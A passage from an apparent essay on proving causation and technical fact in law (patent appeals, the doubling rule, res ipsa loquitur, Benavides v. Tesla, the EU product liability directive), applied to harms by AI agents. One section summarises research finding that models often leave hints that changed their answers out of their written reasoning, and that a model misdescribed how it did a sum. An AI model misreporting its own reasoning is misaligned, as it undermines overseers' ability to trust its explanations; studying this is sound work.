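Suppose a disputed term has two possible meanings, and the trial judge and the appeals court each choose the right one 83 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in about 28 percent of cases (2 × 0.83 × 0.17), which is the rate Moore found. When they disagree, the appeals court will be right only half the time. If the appeals court never made mistakes, a 28 percent reversal rate would mean that trial judges were right 72 percent of the time. We cannot tell these situations apart from reversal rates alone. The malpractice researchers had independent doctors re-examine the files, but neither Moore nor Schwartz had independent engineers read the patents.

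Moore looked for differences among the appeals judges. They dissented over only 3 percent of the disputed terms. Judges with technical backgrounds were as likely as the others to reject a trial judge's reading, and so were judges with earlier patent experience. This is weak evidence about the value of technical knowledge, because the judges decided in panels of three and usually agreed, so the comparison would miss a chemist's influence on the other two judges.

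The rate also depends on which cases reach the court. Parties appeal about half of patent cases, compared with a tenth of other cases. They may appeal the cases in which the trial judge was most clearly wrong, or they may appeal the close cases and settle the rest.

Reversals fell after the Federal Circuit restated its method for interpreting patent claims in *Phillips v. AWH* (2005), telling judges to rely mainly on the patent's own text and history. *Phillips* was still the court's most-cited precedent in 2025, according to Crouch's *Federal Circuit's Top Precedents (2025)*. In Schwartz's data, the share of cases overturned for claim construction fell from 41.6 percent in 2004 to 19.4 percent in 2006. Anderson and Menell's *Informal Deference* (2014) found a lasting decline in the share of disputed terms reversed, from nearly four in ten before *Phillips* to about a quarter afterwards.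 Clearer instructions may have improved trial judges' work, but the appeals judges may also have begun to defer without saying so, as the paper's title suggests.

The Supreme Court required some deference in *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), a dispute over the term "molecular weight", which chemists can calculate in three ways. The trial judge had heard experts and found which one a skilled reader would have in mind. Flibbert and Johns explain that the Federal Circuit must now accept such factual findings unless they are clearly wrong. The Federal Circuit then reconsidered the *Teva* patent, accepted the finding about how chemists read one of its figures, and still held the claim too unclear to be valid. The ruling did not change cases in which the trial judge relied only on the patent's text and history, and nine months later Law360 (2015) found the court still reviewing those afresh.

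Recent figures cover all patent issues, so they are not directly comparable with Moore's. *Fed. Circ. Patent Decisions In 2024* (Bagatell, 2025) reports that the Federal Circuit fully upheld 57 percent of trial court decisions in 2022, 76 percent in 2023 and 73 percent in 2024. Sterne Kessler's *2025 Federal Circuit IP Appeals Data and Trends* (2026) puts the rate at around two-thirds. Trial judges can hardly have improved enough in one year to explain the 19-point rise from 2022 to 2023, so the mix of cases or the appeals judges' attitudes must have changed, or chance played a large part.

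### Uniform law and its price

The best argument for the Federal Circuit is uniformity. The country has one body of patent law instead of a dozen, and a company can no longer choose a friendly appeals court by choosing where to sue. Semet cites a study by Atkinson and colleagues that found trial courts in different districts became more alike in how often they upheld patents. She also quotes Dreyfuss, whose 1989 study credited the court with improving the "precision and accuracy of patent law".

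Uniformity didn't make litigation predictable, however. Companies still shopped for a favorable trial court, and in 2015 about half of the defendants in infringement suits were sued in a single district in eastern Texas, known for juries that favored patent owners. A uniform rule can also be a bad one. If a regional court adopts a bad rule, a court in another region can reject it and show how the alternative works, but the Federal Circuit has no peer court to do this. Nard and Duffy, also cited by Semet, blame this for an "isolated and sterile jurisprudence". Dreyfuss assessed the court again in 2004 and 2008, more guardedly than the first time and with more attention to the Supreme Court's renewed interest in patents.

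Critics also accused the court of favoring patent owners. Lunney found that the share of patents that courts held invalid fell from about 50 percent before 1982 to about 25 percent in 1994–1995. Some of this was probably intended, since Congress designed the court partly to make the law more favorable to patents, according to Lemley and colleagues (2014) in *Does Familiarity Breed Contempt Among Judges Deciding Patent Cases?*

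The Supreme Court, whose justices are generalists, intervened several times. The Federal Circuit had a general rule that a patent owner who proved infringement could get the infringing product banned. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the justices unanimously required courts to weigh the circumstances instead, as they do in other fields. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), a case about a gas pedal with an electronic sensor, they rejected the Federal Circuit's rigid test for whether an invention was too obvious to patent. The test looked for a specific reason to combine existing ideas, and the justices thought it left too little room for common sense.

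In *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014), the Supreme Court agreed with the Federal Circuit that patents on a computerized way of settling financial trades were invalid, though the case is often listed with these reversals. The Federal Circuit's specialist judges had been so divided that no majority agreed on the reasons. The justices set the rule that an abstract idea does not become patentable just because a computer carries it out.

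The court's drift toward patent owners has since reversed. In 2024 owners lost 38 of the 40 appeals about whether their inventions were eligible for patents, and they won outright in only 19 percent of all patent appeals. In 2025 the court found claims eligible only once, according to Bagatell. These rates partly reflect who appeals, since most appeals come from owners who have already lost. But Bagatell's index of how often the court sides with owners was also markedly lower in 2023 and 2024 than in the previous five years. Lemley and colleagues found that trial judges with more patent experience were less likely to find infringement, so specialization does not always favor patent owners.

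The Supreme Court mostly corrected the Federal Circuit on legal rules. The justices could see that the Federal Circuit's test was too rigid without understanding pedals better than that court did. Like the Federal Circuit, the Supreme Court prevails because it has the last word, so its reversals don't prove that it was right. Many patent lawyers think *Alice* made the law less predictable.

### Putting scientists on the bench

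Other systems make scientists and engineers judges. Germany's Federal Patent Court, founded in 1961, decides whether patents are valid in panels of five, three of whom have technical degrees and professional experience. Many are former patent examiners. Hess, Müller-Stoy and Wintermeier (2014) found that the court invalidated, in whole or in part, roughly four in five of the patents it ruled on from 2010 to 2013. Examiners with similar training had granted those patents, so technical training doesn't guarantee agreement. The figure doesn't show that either group reads patents badly, because the judges often had evidence that the examiners had not seen, and challengers presumably attack weak patents.

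German courts staffed only by lawyers decide patent infringement, often before technical judges rule on the patent's validity. Cremers and colleagues (2016) documented cases in which defendants lost infringement suits over patents that later proved invalid.

The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 and covers 18 EU countries, can decide infringement and validity together. It draws technical judges from a pool and matches them to the field, so a biologist can sit on a case about antibodies. Many also work as patent attorneys, which creates a risk of conflicts of interest. In July 2024 a Munich panel that included a technical judge revoked an Amgen patent on cholesterol-lowering antibodies because it considered the invention obvious. In November 2025 the appeals panel, which also included technical judges, disagreed and restored the patent.

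Since 2012, anyone has been able to challenge a granted US patent before three administrative judges at the patent office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board. The law requires these judges to have both legal knowledge and scientific ability. In 2024, the Federal Circuit fully upheld 86 percent of the board's decisions, compared with 73 percent of trial courts' decisions. *Federal Circuit PTAB Appeal Statistics for December 2025* (Rice, Klodowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court affirmed the board on every issue in 14 of 17 cases that month.

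The gap might reflect expertise, but the two kinds of appeal also raise different questions. The Federal Circuit defers to the board's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. The board also applies a lower standard of proof than a court, so it can cancel a patent that a court would have to uphold on the same evidence. The board's judges are less independent than court judges. The Supreme Court held in *Arthrex* (2021) that the patent office's politically appointed director must be able to overrule them.

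A technical judge can follow an explanation that would confuse a lawyer, and can ask a witness the awkward question that opposing counsel missed. This should help most in choosing between two sincere and well-qualified witnesses, the task Brewer's non-experts do worst. But if the lawyers on the panel defer to the technical judge, one person decides the technical question, and that person's mistakes may go unchallenged, just as a private technical adviser's may.

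The record gives good reason to expect specialized courts to apply the law more consistently and perhaps to work faster. It offers little direct evidence that they reach the right answer more often, partly because their decisions are usually measured against another court's. In a dispute between human engineers, a judge trained in the same field could still narrow the expertise gap considerably. But technical judges come from the same universities, companies and patent offices as the experts they review, so an AI agent that had surpassed the profession would have surpassed them too.

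Patent judges also have an advantage that other courts would lack, because a patent is invalid unless it describes the invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. An AI agent that approves a bridge design or changes a drug dose does not have to provide a comparable description.

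## Proving causation when the mechanism is unknown

A plaintiff can win a lawsuit over a drug even if nobody knows how it causes harm, just as an inventor can patent a drug without knowing why it works. The plaintiff still has to show that the drug caused the injury. Courts decide this partly from statistics, and some of their methods would carry over to AI agents whose reasoning nobody can follow.

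### But-for, general and specific causation

In the basic legal sense, called but-for causation, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. The act has to be necessary but need not be enough on its own, so every injury has many causes. *Scientific Evidence of Factual Causation* (Gold, Green and Sanders, 2016) gives the example of a couple whose child becomes a pilot and crashes 20 years later. Their decision to have the child is a but-for cause of the crash, but separate rules on the scope of liability prevent them from being held liable.

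Cases about drugs and chemicals raise two causal questions. General causation is whether the substance can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it did so in this case. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains that epidemiology, the study of disease in groups of people, focuses on general causation. Specific causation depends on what would have happened to one person without the exposure, which nobody can observe once that person has been exposed. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* (Höfler, 2005) concludes that researchers can usually estimate only an average effect across many people.

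### Inferring a cause from statistics

After the Supreme Court set a new test for expert evidence in Daubert, it sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Two children had limb defects, and their mothers had taken Bendectin, a morning sickness drug prescribed to about 17.5 million pregnant women in the US. Scientists did not know how any drug causes such defects. The court's opinion, reprinted in Environmental Law Reporter's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), explains why this did not necessarily defeat the claim. For example, if 50 people with nothing else in common get food poisoning after eating at the same restaurant, we can blame the restaurant without testing the food.

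Courts usually need several kinds of evidence. Epidemiologists study people but can rarely control who is exposed, while toxicologists control the dose but work with animals and cells. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) describes how each field helps check the other's findings.

A statistical link may also not be causal. Coffee drinkers might get more lung cancer only because more of them smoke. *Tackling Societal Challenges Related to Ageing and Transport Transition* lists nine considerations, proposed by the statistician Austin Bradford Hill in 1965, that experts often use to judge whether a link is causal. They include how strong the link is, whether other studies find it, whether larger doses do more harm and whether a causal explanation is biologically plausible. No set number of them is needed to establish causation,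 and the only indispensable one is that the cause came before the effect.

To move from general to specific causation, a doctor may list the possible causes of a patient's illness and rule them out one by one. This method works poorly when most cases have no known cause, as with birth defects. One Bendectin expert, Dr. Palmer, was willing to testify that the drug had caused these children's defects. He had examined their medical records but could not explain how he had ruled out the other possible causes, and the court excluded his opinion.

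### The doubling rule

The other experts relied on probabilities, so the court had to decide how large an increase in risk would be enough. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unexposed people get a disease and exposure multiplies the risk by RR, the relative risk. Among 1,000 exposed people there will be RR cases on average, and 1 of them would have happened anyway. The share attributed to the exposure is therefore

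(RR − 1)/RR

An exposure with a relative risk of 1.5 accounts for 33 percent of the disease cases among exposed people, and one with a relative risk of 3 accounts for 67 percent. The share passes 50 percent, and so meets the "more likely than not" standard, only when the relative risk is above 2.

Limb defects occur in about one birth in 1,000. Applying California law, the Ninth Circuit required evidence that the rate was more than twice as high among children whose mothers took Bendectin. None of the statistical experts claimed that. Several would say only that the drug was "capable of causing" defects, which is general causation, and the manufacturer won without a trial. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks* lists other US rulings that apply the same threshold.

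The judges admitted that the rule would produce unjust results, and it also creates odd incentives. A manufacturer pays for none of the cases if the relative risk is 1.9, when it has caused 47 percent of them, but pays for all of them if the relative risk is 2.1, when it has caused 52 percent.

Information about the plaintiff can raise the probability of causation above 50 percent. Suppose the relative risk is 1.5, but smoking accounts for 60 percent of the background cases and the plaintiff has never smoked. Her background risk is 0.4 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the exposure adds 0.5 in 1,000 for smokers and nonsmokers alike, the probability that it caused her illness is 0.5/0.9, or 56 percent. The Ninth Circuit accepted this kind of argument in principle, but the Bendectin experts had not made it.

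Greenland and Robins (1988), in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions*, raise the more basic objection that the formula can understate the share of cases an exposure helped cause. They imagine a group of former soldiers exposed to radiation from a nuclear test, 24 of whom develop leukemia within 20 years. Without the radiation there would have been 18 cases, so the relative risk is 1.33 and the formula gives an attributable fraction of 25 percent. That is correct if the radiation gave leukemia to six people who would otherwise not have developed it. But the radiation might instead have brought on every case five years early, so that six cases that would have appeared after the 20 years appeared within them. In that case, the radiation would have helped cause all 24.

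The statistics are the same in both cases, and telling the two apart takes biological knowledge that is rarely available. Höfler notes that courts count an exposure as a cause if it made the disease happen sooner. The formula therefore gives a minimum probability of causation for a typical plaintiff. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, concludes that a relative risk below 2 does not show on its own whether causation is more likely than not. The Ninth Circuit was therefore wrong to write that such a figure "actually tends to disprove legal causation". Defenders of the rule can still reply that the plaintiff has the burden of proof and doesn't meet it by showing that the true probability might be higher.

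### Market shares and lost chances

Courts have relaxed the proof of causation in a few situations where the usual rule would let careless defendants avoid liability. In Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories (1980), women sued over DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made it, and after so many years the women could not show whose pills their mothers took. The California Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each company would pay in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it could not have made the pills the plaintiff's mother took.

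Market-share liability makes each company pay roughly the right total, even if the results in individual cases are wrong. A company with 20 percent of sales pays 20 percent of the damages, which is about the share of the harm it caused. The doctrine addresses only which companies are liable, so the women still had to prove that DES caused their injuries. It also requires the products to be interchangeable. That might be true of one open-weight AI model that many companies host, but not of competing models that behave differently.

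Under the loss-of-chance doctrine, a patient can recover damages for a reduced chance of survival. In Herskovits v. Group Health (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had allegedly cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39 to 25 percent. He would probably have died anyway, so his family would have received nothing under the ordinary rule, but the Washington Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Courts that award damages in proportion to the lost chance would award 14 percent of the full amount. The House of Lords rejected a similar claim in Gregg v Scott (2005), where the patient's chance had fallen from 42 to 25 percent.

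By the same logic, courts would replace the doubling rule with payment in proportion to the probability of causation. If exposure carried a relative risk of 1.5, the company would pay a third of every exposed victim's damages. *Statistics in Toxic Tort Causation* cites a 1982 proposal of this kind and reports that courts had not adopted it. The change would remove the jump in liability at a relative risk of 2, but in this example the company would not have harmed most of the people it paid.

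### The vaccine injury program

Congress created a no-fault program that lets people who believe a vaccine injured them claim against the government. Judicial officers called special masters decide the claims, and an excise tax on vaccines funds the awards, as Reiss (2026) explains in *Vaccine injury compensation program*.

An official table lists injuries for each vaccine and how soon after vaccination each must appear. A claimant whose injury fits the table, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus shot, does not have to prove causation, and the government pays unless it proves another cause. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries*, the table covers 14 injuries and 16 types of vaccine, and the program has awarded roughly $5 billion on about 12,300 claims since 1988.

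For an injury outside the table, a claimant must meet the test from Althen (2005), a Federal Circuit decision about a woman who developed inflammation of the nervous system after a tetanus vaccine. She had to offer a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect in her own case, and suitable timing. She did not need epidemiological studies or an established mechanism, because the court described the field as "bereft of complete and direct proof". The court later held in Boatmon (2019) that a merely plausible theory is not enough.

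The autism claims failed despite the program's leniency. More than 5,000 families filed, and the special masters heard test cases for all of them. In 2009 they rejected the theory that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism in combination with thimerosal, a preservative that contains mercury. In 2010 they rejected the theory that thimerosal alone causes autism. In one case, the family relied on a laboratory that reported measles virus in their daughter's gut, but the special master found the laboratory's results unreliable. The families lost because large studies had looked for a link and found none, and because the evidence for the proposed mechanism was discredited, not because the mechanism was unknown.

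A presumption of causation leaves the scientific question to whoever writes the vaccine injury table rather than to the court, and the health secretary can change that table by regulation. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who founded an anti-vaccine group before taking that office in 2025, promised that July to fix the compensation program. In January 2026 the government ended its universal recommendation for several childhood vaccines, and in March a federal court blocked key parts of the change. *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* (Seitz and Armour, 2026) reports that in August President Trump issued an order on childhood vaccines and blamed the vaccines for a rise in autism, although Kennedy's own research had yet to produce evidence of a link.

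HHS's *Request for Information* (2026) then asked the public whether to change the categories of vaccine recommendation, and what legal consequences a change would have. The categories matter because a vaccine normally enters the program only after the government recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women. If a secretary added a disputed injury to the table, claimants would no longer need the evidence that the autism families lacked.

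### Rerunning an AI system

An investigator can come much closer to observing the same AI system with and without an exposure. Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent orders pumps with the wrong connector after reading a supplier's web page that contained an error. If someone saved the model, its settings and everything it read, the investigator can correct the error in the saved page and run the agent again. If it now orders the right pumps, the error probably caused the bad order, and the investigator can conclude this without understanding the agent's reasoning.

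A single rerun may mislead, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose the agent orders the wrong pumps in 300 of 1,000 runs with the error and 100 of 1,000 without it. The relative risk is 3, so the doubling formula gives 67 percent. As in Greenland and Robins's example, this is a minimum. At most 100 of the 300 bad orders would have happened anyway, and perhaps none would, so the probability that the error caused this particular order is between 67 and 100 percent.

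An AI system can give different answers to the same question even when its random choice of words is turned off. Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked a model the same question 1,000 times with this randomness off and got 80 different answers, as they reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). The answers varied because the arithmetic changed slightly with the number of requests the server was handling together. After the researchers rewrote the relevant software, all 1,000 answers were identical.

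Rare harms take many more runs to detect. If an input raises the rate of some disaster from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, it would take about 235,000 runs of each version to detect the difference reliably, by a standard statistical calculation. That many runs may be feasible for a short answer but not for a task that takes an agent several days.

Reruns also depend on what the developer and the user have kept. If the developer has replaced the model by the time of the lawsuit, testing the successor shows only what the successor would do. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it has released publicly, for as long as the company exists. But the weights are not enough to repeat a run if the agent read web pages that have since changed and nobody saved copies.

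When several agents act together, changing one input may not show what caused the outcome. Suppose a payment needs approval from two of three reviewing agents, and all three wrongly approve it. Removing any one of them still leaves two approvals, so no single agent is a but-for cause. Courts make an exception to the but-for test when two causes would each have been enough, such as when two fires merge and burn down a house, but here no single approval was enough. The problem disappears if one company supplied all three agents, because a court can ask what would have happened without any of them.

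In a negligence case, the court also has to ask whether the harm would have happened if the defendant had taken more care. The defendant may have been careless in how it trained the model, which is hard to test. An investigator can easily rerun an agent with a safety filter switched on, but rerunning it with better training would mean building another model, and the two sides' experts could disagree about what a carefully trained model would have been like.

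### Whether a model's explanation reveals the cause

Reading the agent's stated reasons would take much less work. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested such reasons with the same method of changing one input. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favored one answer. When the hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning only 25 percent of the time, and in that of DeepSeek's R1 39 percent of the time.

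Those models are now old, and the hints were easy to use without writing anything down. The evaluation group METR repeated the experiment with harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When a model had to work through a hint to use it, the work almost always appeared in its written reasoning. Such reasoning is therefore better evidence about a long calculation than about a bias that needs no calculation. A court should not conclude that something had no influence just because the agent never mentioned it.

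Researchers can instead use interpretability tools to examine a model's internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers could test their account by altering the model's internal activity and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. However, their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

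For now, both kinds of explanation are probably most useful for deciding what to change in a rerun. If an agent's reasoning mentions a supplier's discount, the investigator can rerun the agent without the discount and see whether the order changes. If it doesn't, the explanation is poor evidence of the cause, even if a jury would find it convincing.

### When the harm passes through a person

Better logs would not remove the difficulty of proving causation in the chatbot lawsuits. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, and in January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

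In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of a 16-year-old blame ChatGPT for his suicide. OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused his death, saying that he had shown signs of risk for years and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Rerunning ChatGPT could show what it would have said under different safety settings, but not what the boy would then have done. For that question, courts have to rely on the methods they use in drug cases. Epidemiologists could compare heavy chatbot users with similar people who don't use chatbots, but they would have to account for the possibility that troubled teenagers seek out chatbots more often. Judges can now get some help with the technical side from the latest edition of the federal courts' manual on scientific evidence, which has chapters on computer science and AI, as the law firm Dechert notes. The plaintiffs' larger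 difficulty may be that the companies hold most of the data. The EU's new product liability law addresses this partly by letting courts presume causation in some cases.

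## Res ipsa loquitur and shifting the burden to the party that holds the evidence

When the defendant holds most of the evidence, a court can let the victim win without that evidence unless the defendant explains what happened. The oldest rule of this kind is res ipsa loquitur, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Under this rule, some accidents are themselves evidence of negligence, even if nobody proves what went wrong.

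### The falling barrel

*The Law of Falling Objects* (Webb, 2007) traces the first use of "res ipsa loquitur" in a negligence case to the Court of Exchequer's *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863). A barrel of flour fell from above a Liverpool merchant's shop and injured a man walking past. One witness saw it falling but did not know why. The trial judge ruled that the man had no evidence of negligence, but the appeal judges disagreed. Chief Baron Pollock thought it preposterous to make the victim find witnesses from inside the warehouse. The merchant could ask his own staff and was free to prove that they had not been careless.

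US courts traditionally require three things, which Casebriefs quotes from a later California case:

1. The accident is of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen unless someone is negligent.
2. Whatever caused it was under the defendant's exclusive control.
3. The plaintiff did not contribute to it.

Courts have never agreed on how strong the rule is. The weakest form allows jurors to infer negligence but doesn't require it. A stronger form requires them to find negligence unless the defendant offers evidence against it. The strongest form puts the burden of proof on the defendant, who loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* describes a Florida case in which the difference mattered. The trial judge told jurors they could infer a motorcyclist's negligence unless he proved otherwise, and the appeals court ordered a new trial.

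### The unconscious patient

In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a man woke from an appendix operation with pain in his right arm and shoulder, which later became paralyzed. His experts blamed an injury, probably from pressure. He had been unconscious and could not say who had caused it, and no single doctor or nurse had controlled everything that touched him. The Supreme Court of California still let him use res ipsa loquitur against everyone who had been responsible for him, so each of them had to explain what they had done.

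At a second trial, held without a jury, the judge found against all the defendants. The doctors and nurses who testified said they had seen nothing that could have caused the injury, but the California Court of Appeal upheld the judgment in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1949). Under the rule, the patient won compensation without an explanation of the injury, and some of the people held liable had probably done nothing wrong.

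California's judges did not extend the rule to every medical injury. In *Farber v. Olkon* (1953), they refused to apply it to a patient hurt during electroshock treatment, the procedure at issue in *Bolam*. Fractures were a known risk of the treatment even when it was done carefully, so an injury alone was weak evidence that the doctor had been careless.

### When a rare accident implies negligence

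The first requirement is easy to misread. Suppose 1 occasion in 100 is careless, and accidents follow 1 in 1,000 careless occasions but only 1 in 100,000 careful ones. Over ten million occasions, the 100,000 careless ones would lead to 100 accidents and the 9.9 million careful ones to 99. The chance that an accident followed a careless occasion is therefore 100/199, or about 50.3 percent.

An accident that happens on only 1 in 100,000 careful occasions is one that "ordinarily" doesn't happen without negligence, yet the plaintiff may barely meet the civil standard of proof. Carelessness is rare too, and the chance of negligence depends on how rare it is compared with accidents that happen despite care.

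| Careless occasions | Accidents when careless | Accidents when careful | Chance of negligence, given an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 50.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |

If people are careful on 99 occasions for every careless one, negligence is the more likely explanation for an accident only if carelessness multiplies the accident rate by more than 99. David Kaye analyzed this problem in *Probability Theory Meets Res Ipsa Loquitur* (1979). The American Law Institute's newer wording avoids it by making the test whether this type of accident ordinarily results from negligence. Mark Grady argued in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error* (1994) that the rule suits precautions people must repeat constantly, because even conscientious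 people sometimes forget one.

The last row of the table poses a problem for AI agents. If an agent is careless only once in 10,000 occasions, nearly all of its accidents happen despite its care, unless its careful work has also become much safer. A developer could estimate some of these rates by running its agent many thousands of times with and without a safeguard.

### Products that malfunction

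US courts apply similar reasoning to products. Under the malfunction doctrine, a jury may infer that a product was defective without knowing what the defect was. Section 3 of the American Law Institute's restatement of product liability law requires an accident of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and evidence that other causes were not solely responsible. (A federal judge relied on similar reasoning in the St. John case, over Toyota's throttle software.)

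Florida's version dates from a 1981 case against Maytag. Rabb (2026) reports in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford on July 31, 2026, over a Mustang that exploded in 2017. The owner was badly burned and lost his hands. Experts never found the cause, though one theory was that leaking brake fluid had caught fire.

The inference looks weaker here than in the barrel case. Another company had supercharged the car, and the owner first said that he had been asleep with the engine idling and later that he had been driving. The appeals judges mostly criticized the quality of Ford's arguments, so the ruling is limited evidence of how broadly the doctrine applies.

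Anyone can see that a car has malfunctioned if it explodes. But if a patient dies after an AI agent chose an unusual treatment, it takes medical knowledge to tell whether the agent malfunctioned or made a sound choice, and res ipsa loquitur was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

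The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes the dispute over evidence that followed. After a crash, a Tesla normally sends the company a file that shows what its cameras and software detected. The plaintiffs began asking for this data in May 2023. Tesla said it had searched its servers and concluded that the car had never sent the file. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the car's computers from the Florida Highway Patrol. Their experts recovered the whole file that autumn and discovered that Tesla had received it after the crash.

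In *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui report that a hacker working for the plaintiffs used a laptop to find the key data within minutes. The data had been marked for deletion. Tesla's lawyer called the company "clumsy" but denied that it had hidden anything.

The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to rule in their favor without a trial, or at least to treat the alleged defect as proven. She refused because she found too little evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or destroyed the data, and because the plaintiffs had the data three months before trial. She ordered Tesla to pay what the search had cost them.

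That remedy gives companies little reason to search thoroughly. Suppose a damaging file would add $20 million to a company's expected damages, and outsiders have a one-in-four chance of recovering it at a cost of $1 million. A company that fails to find its own copy saves $15 million in damages on average and expects to repay $250,000 in recovery costs. It may lose more if jurors learn what happened. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute probably had a "significant impact on the verdict".

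The case did not depend on res ipsa loquitur. Bloom dismissed the manufacturing defect claim but let the failure-to-warn claim go to the jury (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). The jury also heard that Autopilot was badly designed. The plaintiffs used the recovered file to show jurors a video in which the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Tesla's lawyer said the video proved that an attentive driver could have reacted in time, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed the car failing to warn that the road was ending.

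On August 1, 2025, the jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* puts the full compensation at $59 million for Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's share of that was about $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026 because the evidence "more than supported" it.

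Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting the company in July 2026. The states want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, or about $128 million.

Companies can also bury evidence instead of losing it. Electrek reports that a judge in another wrongful-death suit found that Tesla had thousands of pages of relevant reports. The company produced about 123,000 pages of "virtually useless" documents four days before a hearing on sanctions.

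### The EU's presumptions, step by step

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, without proof of negligence. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

1. **Disclosure.** If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court orders the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form.
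2. **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the defendant fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
3. **Presumed causation for typical damage.** Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect.
4. **Excessive difficulty.** Even after disclosure, technical or scientific complexity may make proof excessively difficult. The claimant then has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is "likely", and the court presumes the rest.
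5. **Rebuttal.** The defendant can try to disprove anything the court has presumed.

In explaining these rules, the Council of the European Union's text gives an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A claimant who says that an AI system is too complex to explain doesn't have to show what makes it so. According to the text, courts often demand "a high degree of probability", which the fourth step relaxes. In Ireland, where the usual standard is already "more likely than not", that step may change little unless courts read "likely" to mean something less.

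In *Benavides*, the second step would have helped the plaintiffs more than US law did, because the directive doesn't require a deliberate failure to disclose. But the step covers only evidence the defendant has. If a company says a file doesn't exist, the court has to decide whether to believe it. The plaintiffs could not show Tesla was wrong until the hacker found the data. Compulsory logging is a better answer, because a product that lacks the logs required by law is presumed defective.

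The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 8, 2026. (The original text said December 9, and the EU corrected it in May.) Member states have until December 9 to bring their laws into line, so courts have not yet applied these presumptions. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, but member states may keep existing exceptions to this defense and add new ones for particular kinds of product.

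The directive leaves out much of the harm that AI agents might do. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as a bad investment, and companies cannot claim for their own losses. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes its subject as disclosure and the burden of proof for damage caused by AI systems. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A person harmed by a business that used an AI agent carelessly therefore mostly depends on national law.

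### When the developer cannot explain either

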